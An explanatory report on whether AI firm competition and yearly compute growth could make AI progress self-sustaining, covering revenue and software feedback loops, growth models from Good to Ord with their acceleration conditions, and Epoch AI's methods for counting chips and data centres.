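# Can competition between AI firms and yearly growth in computing power make AI progress self-sustaining?

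## The argument and the terms it uses

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, and they buy more of these chips every year. The computing power used for AI, usually called *compute*, has at least doubled annually in recent years. Some forecasters think this growth can become self-sustaining. More compute produces better AI, which both earns money for more chips and does part of the research behind the next model. If these two effects are strong enough, AI progress would keep speeding up without any increase in outside help, such as investors' money or newly hired researchers.

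The argument is that competition pushes AI firms to spend more, that this spending buys more computing power (compute), and that more compute increases capability (what the models can do). Greater capability then leads to further progress in two ways. In the *revenue loop*, better AI brings in more money, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. In the *software loop*, AI improves the algorithms used to make the next AI, which can then be better even if the number of chips stays the same.

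OpenAI describes both routes in its own publications. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the revenue loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*: "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a modest case of AI improving the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers optimise the programs that serve OpenAI's models to customers, and serving costs fell by 20 percent.

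Competition matters to the argument because AI firms' leads are short. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A firm that stopped improving its models would therefore soon be selling something people can run at home, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that companies face pressure to keep developing better models. Anthropic's spending plans are consistent with that pressure. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the figure from the filing the company made before offering shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

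Competitive pressure doesn't always lead to bigger models, though. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives market pressure as a likely reason, since a larger run would have taken longer. Competition can also push prices down, which leaves less revenue to spend on chips.

### From Good's machine to the chip loop

The idea of the software loop is much older than the chip boom. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could produce successors superior to itself. The result would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and humans would never need to invent anything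 else.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later split this reasoning into premises: AI more intelligent than any human will exist, and if it exists, AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice will follow. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI designs faster processors, and says either could happen without the other. Suppose a doubling of processor speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. Once AI does the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The infinite series of doublings would take four years in total, though physical limits would stop it well before that.

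The weak word in Good's sentence is "unquestionably", because machines can keep improving and still level off. If each redesign yields half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if another input, such as chips for experiments, becomes the bottleneck. Good does not include chips or money in his argument.

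80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a careers-advice organisation, puts them in. Its chip argument begins with the observation that output of AI chips is doubling roughly every year. Nvidia, the largest seller, more than doubled its data-centre revenue in each of three years, and a dollar bought over 30 percent more performance each year, so computing power produced grew by at least 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times annually. The article rounds this down to a yearly doubling of the total stock. (The rounding is cautious, since a stock fed by output growing 2.6-fold a year would itself end up growing 2.6-fold.)

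In this loop, twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, which should earn almost twice the revenue. They also allow twice as much training, which makes each copy more useful, so revenue should more than double. That revenue then buys better chips. On the article's reading of semiconductor history, each doubling of investment in chips raised computing power about fivefold. 80,000 Hours concludes that this loop has "stronger evidence" behind it than the software loop, which depends on whether doubling research effort, with the chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that it does, but allows that the improvement could be smaller.

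There is some reason to doubt the claim that revenue more than doubles. 80,000 Hours cites yearly growth of 3–4 times in compute at the leading firms and 4–5 times in revenue. Friar reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and $2 billion of annualised revenue in 2023, and about 1.9 gigawatts and just over $20 billion in 2025. That is roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in both years, and since newer chips do more calculation per watt, revenue per calculation probably fell. Both sets of figures are also consistent with investors paying for the chips and customers then using them.

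Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, rank the loops in the same order as 80,000 Hours. In what they call a rough research note, they give the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, AI-designed chip technology 65 percent, and AI-run chip production 80 percent. These estimates exclude obstacles such as regulation and assume that AI has already taken over the work, including building chip factories with robots. They therefore lend little support to a revenue loop that depends on human-built factories today.

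The loops also differ in *generation time*, which is how long one cycle takes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to get a new chip technology into factories and build up a stock, and years to construct new factories. The loop that relies on training new models could therefore run fastest, though it has the weakest evidence.

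### What compute does, and what algorithms add

*Training compute* is the number of operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic. GPT-4.5 makes a good example because Epoch AI estimated the size of its training cluster directly: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Take 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2, and the bill is about $400 million. (The H100 also serves as a yardstick for capacity. An *H100-equivalent* is as much computing power as one of these chips supplies, which lets analysts add up different makes.)

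*Experimental compute* is the computing power used for research runs that don't produce the released model, such as a small trial of a new training method. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on reports of documents that investors saw before the year ended. Only 9.6 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Experiments took much of the rest, along with work such as generating synthetic training data. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap between the two in operations performed is probably smaller.

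This is how GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though developing it probably took more compute overall. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

*Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model after training. ChatGPT uses it to answer questions, which cost OpenAI about $1.8 billion in 2024. It also includes a firm's own use of its models, such as having an AI agent write code for the next training run. Firms earn money from inference in the revenue loop and use it to run AI researchers in the software loop.

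Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with a third of the operations triples efficiency. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

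*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A firm that uses four times as many operations in training, with algorithms three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold. This assumes that an improvement in algorithms raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale of training, which is doubtful.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Some authors report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, it is $g^t$ times as large after $t$ years. Setting $g^t = 2$ and solving for $t$ gives

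$$\text{doubling time in months} = \frac{12 \times \ln 2}{\ln g}.$$

Growth by a factor of 2 a year means doubling every 12 months. A factor of 2.5 means doubling about every 9 months, 3.3 about every 7 months, and 5 about every 5 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Cunningham and colleagues use an earlier Epoch AI estimate that capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. The 700-fold gain in efficiency since GPT-2 also works out to about 2.5-fold a year. When two sources of growth combine, their factors multiply. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 6.25-fold a year and double every four and a half months.

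Anything that grows by the same factor each year has a constant doubling time, however large the factor. Each big step in capability so far, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, has required multiplying the inputs, so compute that doubles every year produces steps at a steady pace. Progress accelerates, in Davidson and colleagues' sense, when the steps come faster and faster, which requires the doubling time of effective compute to shrink.

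### Three meanings of "self-sustaining"

In its most modest sense, "self-sustaining" means that growth pays for itself. Anthropic looks close to this on current costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense with revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the period at plus $3.9 billion. But the growth it plans would cost $567 billion, more than seventeen years of revenue at the first-half rate, so the plan works only if sales keep rising steeply or someone else puts in money.

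Other writers use "self-sustaining" to mean that AI labour replaces human labour in continuing progress, as in Good's picture of machines designing all later machines. This could make progress much faster without making it keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues point out that handing research over to AI could bring one large jump in speed, after which the pace might hold steady or slow.

The most demanding meaning is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in any *outside input*, meaning an input whose growth comes from outside the loop under study. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration in nearly this way and use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. Davidson and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any feedback loop of AI improving AI that makes progress very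 fast.

A hypothetical firm shows the difference between growing, funding that growth from revenue, and accelerating. It rents $10 billion of compute this year, and every dollar of compute brings in 80 cents of revenue the following year, all of which it spends on more compute. To double its compute to $20 billion, the firm needs $12 billion from investors on top of its own $8 billion, and to double again the year after, it needs another $24 billion. Its chip count doubles every year, but if the investors leave, its spending shrinks by a fifth each year. If every dollar of compute brought in two dollars instead, the firm could double its compute every year without investors, but it still wouldn't be accelerating. To accelerate, it would need the return on each dollar to rise as its models improved, or its algorithms to improve ever faster.

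If investors pay for the yearly doubling of compute, the doubling is an outside input, and the progress it drives is fast but not self-sustaining. This seems to be roughly the situation today. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI labs fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue, and OpenAI lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for its growth.

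Investors pay partly because the models keep improving, so some of their money belongs to the revenue loop. Money from a customer or a shareholder counts as part of that loop only if a gain in capability brought it in. This is hard to determine in practice, and expectations can run ahead of sales for years. What counts as an outside input also depends on the loop. The software loop holds chips fixed, so growth in chips is always an outside input to it, even if AI revenue paid for all of them.

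Each link in the chain needs its own kind of evidence. Company accounts bear on whether rivalry drives the spending, and on whether more capable AI earns enough revenue to fund it or investors cover the shortfall. Counts of chips and training runs measure how much compute the spending buys, but they don't show who paid for it. Scaling studies, which compare models trained with different amounts of compute, test the step from compute to capability. Evidence on the step from capability back to research comes from experiments and laboratory reports on how much AI speeds up the people who build it. Theory gives the threshold a whole loop must pass before it accelerates, and statistical studies try to estimate whether today's loops are above or below it. Projections of power, chip supply and finance bear on how long compute can keep doubling, whoever pays for it. Expert forecasts are judgements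 about the whole chain, so they can't show which link is weak.

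## Theory: when a feedback loop speeds itself up

### Early models of runaway growth

The speed explosion that Chalmers describes, with infinitely many doublings in four years, goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who used slower figures in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he argued that it would halve in two years once artificial researchers equalled the human scientific community. The four-year series is a later simplification, which Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

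Solomonoff's model has two equations. Write $c$ for the size of the research community, human and artificial together, $x$ for the computing power that a dollar buys, and $R$ for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = kc.$$

Money adds researchers at a rate that depends on the price of computing, and those researchers lower that price. The research community becomes infinitely large in a finite time for any positive $R$, even though $R$ stays constant. This takes less than five years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of every human computer scientist. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that money, and between 21 and 22 with a hundredth. Because no outside input grows, Solomonoff's loop meets the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

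Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before growth got that far, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was likely first. The second equation is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement, however far computing has already come.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for weaker assumptions that would still produce a *singularity*, a date at which the curve becomes infinite. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes, much as Solomonoff had, that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduces the problem to a single quantity that grows at a rate equal to some power of itself. If the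 exponent is above 1, the quantity becomes infinite in finite time. This takes one unit of time with an exponent of 2, ten units with 1.1, and a hundred with 1.01.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits Moravec with a still weaker condition, under which each generation of machines needn't double the speed of the last. Suppose every new generation takes two years of its designers' own working time. If the $n$th generation runs $n^2$ times as fast as the first, the generations take two years, six months, under three months and so on in calendar time, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If it runs only $n$ times as fast, ten generations take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15, and the total has no limit. Speeds need to grow only slightly faster than in this second case for the total to be finite.

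Even if computing power did shoot up like this, intelligence might not. Hutter, a computer scientist who works on formal definitions of intelligence, imagines spending the extra computing power on a simulated society. If it speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings together, they notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it adds more inhabitants, none of them becomes cleverer, although the larger society may invent more each year. (For a loop of AI research that could be enough, since researchers who think ten times as fast get through more work whether or not they are any cleverer.)

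Hutter also doubts that intelligence can rise without limit. Skill at noughts and crosses is limited by perfect play, and intelligence also has an upper limit on the measure Hutter favours, which averages performance across all possible environments. How explosive the approach to a limit looks depends on the scale. If a chess program's skill $I$ rises steadily to a perfect score of 1, its progress looks unremarkable, but on the scale $1/(1-I)$ its skill goes to infinity as it reaches perfect play. Hutter still finds it plausible that machines could be far more intelligent than people, and leaves open whether that would count as an explosion.

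### The condition for the software loop

What Solomonoff left out, that ideas get harder to find, is central to the growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the amount by which it rises per unit of time, and $L$ the number of researchers. In Jones's model

$$\dot A = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

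where $\delta$ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ is above 0, because they find the easy improvements first.

Acceleration depends on the growth rate, $\dot A / A$, which equals $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency would halve the growth rate, and restoring it would take twice as many researchers even with $\lambda$ at its maximum of 1. In Jones's account of economic history, a growing population supplied the additional researchers.

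AI changes this because better algorithms also add researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. The exponent on $A$ then rises from $1-\beta$ to $1-\beta+\lambda$, which is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. This happens when the extra researchers add more to progress than the shortage of easy ideas takes away. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) states the same test using the *returns to research effort*, which is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in Jones's notation. Progress slows if the ratio is below 1, keeps a steady pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1.

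Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, but not of intelligence. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Cunningham and colleagues' version covers AI that does only part of the research. Efficiency raises AI capability, $C$, and capability helps researchers find further improvements. Efficiency therefore affects new improvements by two routes, one direct and one through capability. Multiplying the elasticities along each route and adding the routes together gives the total elasticity, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

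$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$, for example, is the percentage change in new improvements that follows from 1 percent more capability.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 percent. It also raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability adds 0.2 percent to the flow. The flow then rises by 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 percent. Efficiency's growth rate is the flow of improvements divided by the level of efficiency, so it falls, because the flow has grown by less than efficiency has. If a later model is more useful to researchers and each percent of capability adds 0.3 percent, the flow rises by 1.1 percent and the growth rate rises too.

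This test works even though capability has no natural unit. Squaring every capability score would double the apparent effect of efficiency on capability and halve the apparent effect of capability on research, so their product would not change.

A small difference in the elasticity matters a lot over time. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. After that, improvements arrive $2^{\mathcal E}$ times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes $2^{1-\mathcal E}$ times as long.

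| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Sixth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 24 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. At 1.2, each takes 13 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 93 months in total.

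Progress can be fast without accelerating, though. If automation made every doubling ten times faster, progress with an elasticity of 0.8 would reach the thousandfold gain in two years, well ahead of the bottom row of the table, even though each doubling would take longer than the one before. Ord makes a similar point about danger, arguing that research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year without any acceleration.

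### Why the elasticity may change

The table holds the elasticity constant, but it is unlikely to stay constant for long. If AI can do only some research tasks, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck, and further gains in AI capability add less and less. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have the same effect, because even a million AI researchers would discover little without chips to test their ideas on. Data could also run short.

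Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example involving training compute, $T$. Suppose capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$. Better algorithms raise capability until $A$ catches up with $T$, and then have no effect until more chips are added. In that case, the software loop could never run for long without more compute. There is some evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, which supports this view. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. AI working with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

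Jones's model may also overstate how much harder new ideas become to find. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* warns that people who study AI and growth may rely too much on this type of model. Research on any one product may get harder while research as a whole doesn't, because firms can drop a product that is hard to improve and start on a new one. If AI researchers can likewise switch to a new method when an old one stops yielding progress, estimates of $\beta$ based on the history of single methods will be too high.

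### Adding the revenue loop

So far, the stock of chips has been fixed. Cunningham and colleagues let it grow by adding output, $Y$, which can stand for a whole economy's GDP or one firm's revenue. More capability raises output, and output pays for more compute and data. Acceleration then requires three terms to add up to more than 1:

$$\underbrace{m\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}}_{\text{better algorithms}} + \underbrace{(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}_{\text{money for training}} + \underbrace{m\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,E})\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{money for research compute}} > 1.$$

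The multiplier $m$ is $1/(1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A})$, which is larger when past improvements help more with new ones. $D$ is data, $E$ is experimental compute and $K$ is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The first term is the software loop's condition, rearranged. The second term covers revenue spent on training compute and data, which raise capability directly. The third covers revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

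Loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent rise in a firm's capability increases its revenue by 0.4 percent and its flow of new algorithms by 0.2 percent. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in either efficiency or training compute raises capability by 1 percent, that efficiency's direct effect on new improvements is 0.5 (so $m$ is 2), and that the two kinds of research compute have a combined elasticity of 0.3. If we ignore data, the three terms are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.24, which add up to 1.04. Without the revenue, only the first 0.4 would remain.

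The second term can also be enough without any algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms stay fixed and 1 percent more training compute raises capability enough to bring in 1.2 percent more revenue. If the firm spends that revenue on chips, its purchases grow faster than its stock of chips, and the stock follows the bottom row of the table. This loop accelerates if doubling compute more than doubles revenue, as 80,000 Hours expects it to. OpenAI's revenue has grown roughly in line with its computing capacity in gigawatts. That would put it near the threshold at best, because its algorithms also improved over those years and must account for some of the revenue.

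The condition generously assumes that purchases of compute rise one-for-one with revenue and that old chips never need replacing. The single-firm version also assumes that the firm's growth doesn't much affect the prices it pays. That is reasonable for one small buyer, but when several large firms expand at once, they bid up the price of chips and power. They also undercut each other's prices for AI. Competition therefore reduces how much extra compute firms can buy when their AI becomes more capable.

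Competition could also push firms to reinvest a larger share of their revenue. This would make the loop run faster, just as a bigger $R$ makes Solomonoff's infinity arrive sooner. But it wouldn't raise the elasticity, so it couldn't turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. A firm that already reinvests all its revenue can invest more only with investors' money.

### Several loops at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises the theory to a network of research sectors that can make each other more productive. For example, suppose a 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises the flow of software improvements by 0.6 percent and the flow of chip improvements by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent gain in chip performance raises the flow of chip improvements by 0.6 percent and the flow of software improvements by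 0.5 percent. Alone, each sector's growth would slow, because a 1 percent gain would raise its own flow of improvements by less than 1 percent. But if both sectors advance by 1 percent, the flow of improvements in each rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 percent, so growth in both accelerates.

For larger networks, the elasticities between every pair of sectors form a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1 (in the example it is 1.1). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic loop, in which output finances research, and run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite tasks AI can't yet do, if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation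 outside software can matter than for predicting a date, which depends on the inputs.

The sectors are unlikely to start at the same time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson and colleagues add two chip-based loops to the software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at the companies that design chips, manufacture them or make chipmaking machines, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

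Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first, then chip technology, then chip production. AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data, and software research happens entirely on computers. Chip research depends more on specialist knowledge that workers pass on to each other, and its experiments are physical. Chip production also needs capable robots. The delays get longer in the same order, so an accelerating software loop could progress a long way before new factories made any difference.

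The slowest loop has the simplest case for acceleration. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they build new ones, which already gives an elasticity of about 1. Any improvement in robot design raises the elasticity further, unless scarce materials offset it. Progress could therefore still accelerate later if the software loop fizzles out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a burst of software progress stalls after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and chips and factories then drive growth that starts slowly but eventually becomes very fast.

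Economists' growth models tend to treat investment as the main driver of growth. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of automating essentially all work, find that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automating research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from AI automation (2023)* gives part of the reason. Reinvested output can buy more machines but not more people. Once AI can do people's work, reinvested output can buy labour too. In standard models, doubling every physical input doubles output, so any accompanying improvement in technology makes growth accelerate.

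Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, combines investment of this kind with a model of AI development. An increase in effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of that output goes into more compute and research. GATE also makes it costly to expand investment quickly. AI progress in the model therefore depends on how fast an economy can build data centres and chip factories, and is slower than in a software loop running on existing chips.

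### Generation time and the missing infinity

A better training method helps researchers only once somebody has trained a model with it. Most of the equations so far are continuous and leave out this delay, as if every small improvement helped immediately. Ord shows that the delay, called the generation time, determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and each new generation adds the square of the previous generation's capability. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and the fifth new generation reaches about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule becomes infinite after a single generation time. The stepwise version grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date, even under a steeper rule, because any period contains a limited number of generations and each adds a finite amount.

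The steps therefore have to get shorter. Write $T_n$ for the time the $n$th trip round the loop takes and $\Delta A_n$ for what it adds to capability. Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

The first requirement is that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. This holds if each generation takes half as long as the one before, but fails if the $n$th takes $1/n$ as long as the first. The second is that the total gain grows without limit. In the $1/n$ case, generation times shrink too slowly for a singularity, even if every generation multiplies capability by a huge factor. Much smaller gains are enough when the times shrink slightly faster. For example, there is a singularity if the $n$th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only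 $1/n$ to capability.

In the 93-month series, with an elasticity of 1.2, efficiency is doubling every three months by about month 70. If training a new model also takes three months, the curve beyond that point requires models to help develop their successors before their own training is finished. Progress could still be very fast, since one generation can bring several doublings, but efficiency would not become infinite in month 93.

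How far generation times could fall is an open question. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the frictions on an intelligence explosion, along with possible ways around them, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Some loops are already very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same, and thinks it very unlikely that the time for the whole process can approach zero.

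On the path Ord finds plausible, progress begins as an exponential at human speed and accelerates while automation shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then finally levels off near some limit. When each generation's gain rises more than in proportion to capability, growth is by default faster than exponential but still finite at every date.

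In Ord's result, delays make it much harder to reach infinite capability at a finite date, but they don't prevent self-sustaining acceleration. Ord also warns against using acceleration to predict a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and continued in that pattern forever, it would be accelerating, but capability would still be finite at every date. Whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date depends on its whole future course, so an elasticity measured over a limited period can't show whether it will.

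### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

A loop could also speed up without improving most of what people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capability, which helps improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which produces value across the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research. Narrow capability is likely to cover tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code and parts of mathematics, while work that is harder to judge lags behind.

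Let $C_1$ be narrow capability and $C_2$ broad capability. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1.$$

The last term measures how the benefit to broad capability from better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. If the first two terms add up to 1.2, algorithmic progress accelerates. But if that benefit shrinks by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent gain in efficiency, the total is 0.9 and progress in broad capability slows down. This would weaken the revenue loop too, except to the extent that customers pay for narrow skills, as they do for coding.

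The choice of measure can hide the difference. The evaluation group METR reports a model's *time horizon*, or how long people take to do the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. Ord notes that this could go to infinity once a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, even if it was still poor at learning from experience or at original work. Hutter's chess program is a similar case.

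Temporary spurts are likely even within AI research, since AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose a training run's cost splits evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving the second cost lowers the total from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25. AI can never more than double overall efficiency this way, because the first process still costs 50. Some parts also have a ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. The total elasticity could be above 1 during such a spurt, then fall below 1 once the easy part was finished.

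These elasticities have to be estimated from data because theory doesn't determine their size. The condition with revenue has five terms that the software loop doesn't: the effect of capability on output, the effects of training compute and data on capability, and the effects of experimental and inference compute on algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues needed data on past models to estimate the software loop's threshold, which they put at 15 percent more research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates also have to be precise to be of much use. An estimate of 1.0 plus or minus 0.2 for the total elasticity covers every row of the table, in which the time for a millionfold gain ranges from a century to about seven years.

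## Counts of chips, data centres and training runs

Chips, data centres and training runs are all growing exponentially, but at quite different rates. Epoch AI compiles most of the public figures, so an error in its methods would affect much of what follows. The rates below for chip sales, training and price come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline rates updated in November 2026. Those for installed chips and AI agents come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and those for the largest site come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

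| What is growing | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6 | 9 months | year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 5.5 months | year to mid-2026 |
| Largest data centre, by computing power | 3.3 | 7 months | August 2024 to June 2026 |
| Largest data centre, by electrical power | 2.3 | 10 months | since mid-2024 |
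| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 | 5 months | since 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. For Nvidia, it takes quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it between chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At around $30,000 a chip, that makes about 4.2 million chips.

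Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's full model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. One Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the model's estimate of total computing power is roughly 7 percent lower than the total based on Huang's figures. The model also has slightly too many old chips and too few new ones, which would make recent growth look a little slower than it was.

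Other makers' chips are harder to count. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending on them from Broadcom's earnings, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei's chips. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which are calculations on the low-precision numbers that AI firms now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, which they often fall short of in use.

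For most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Growth rates are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because a constant percentage error cancels out. If Epoch AI overstated every quarter's sales by 30 percent, the yearly growth factor would still be right. An error that changes over time, such as a wrong price for a newly launched chip, doesn't cancel out.

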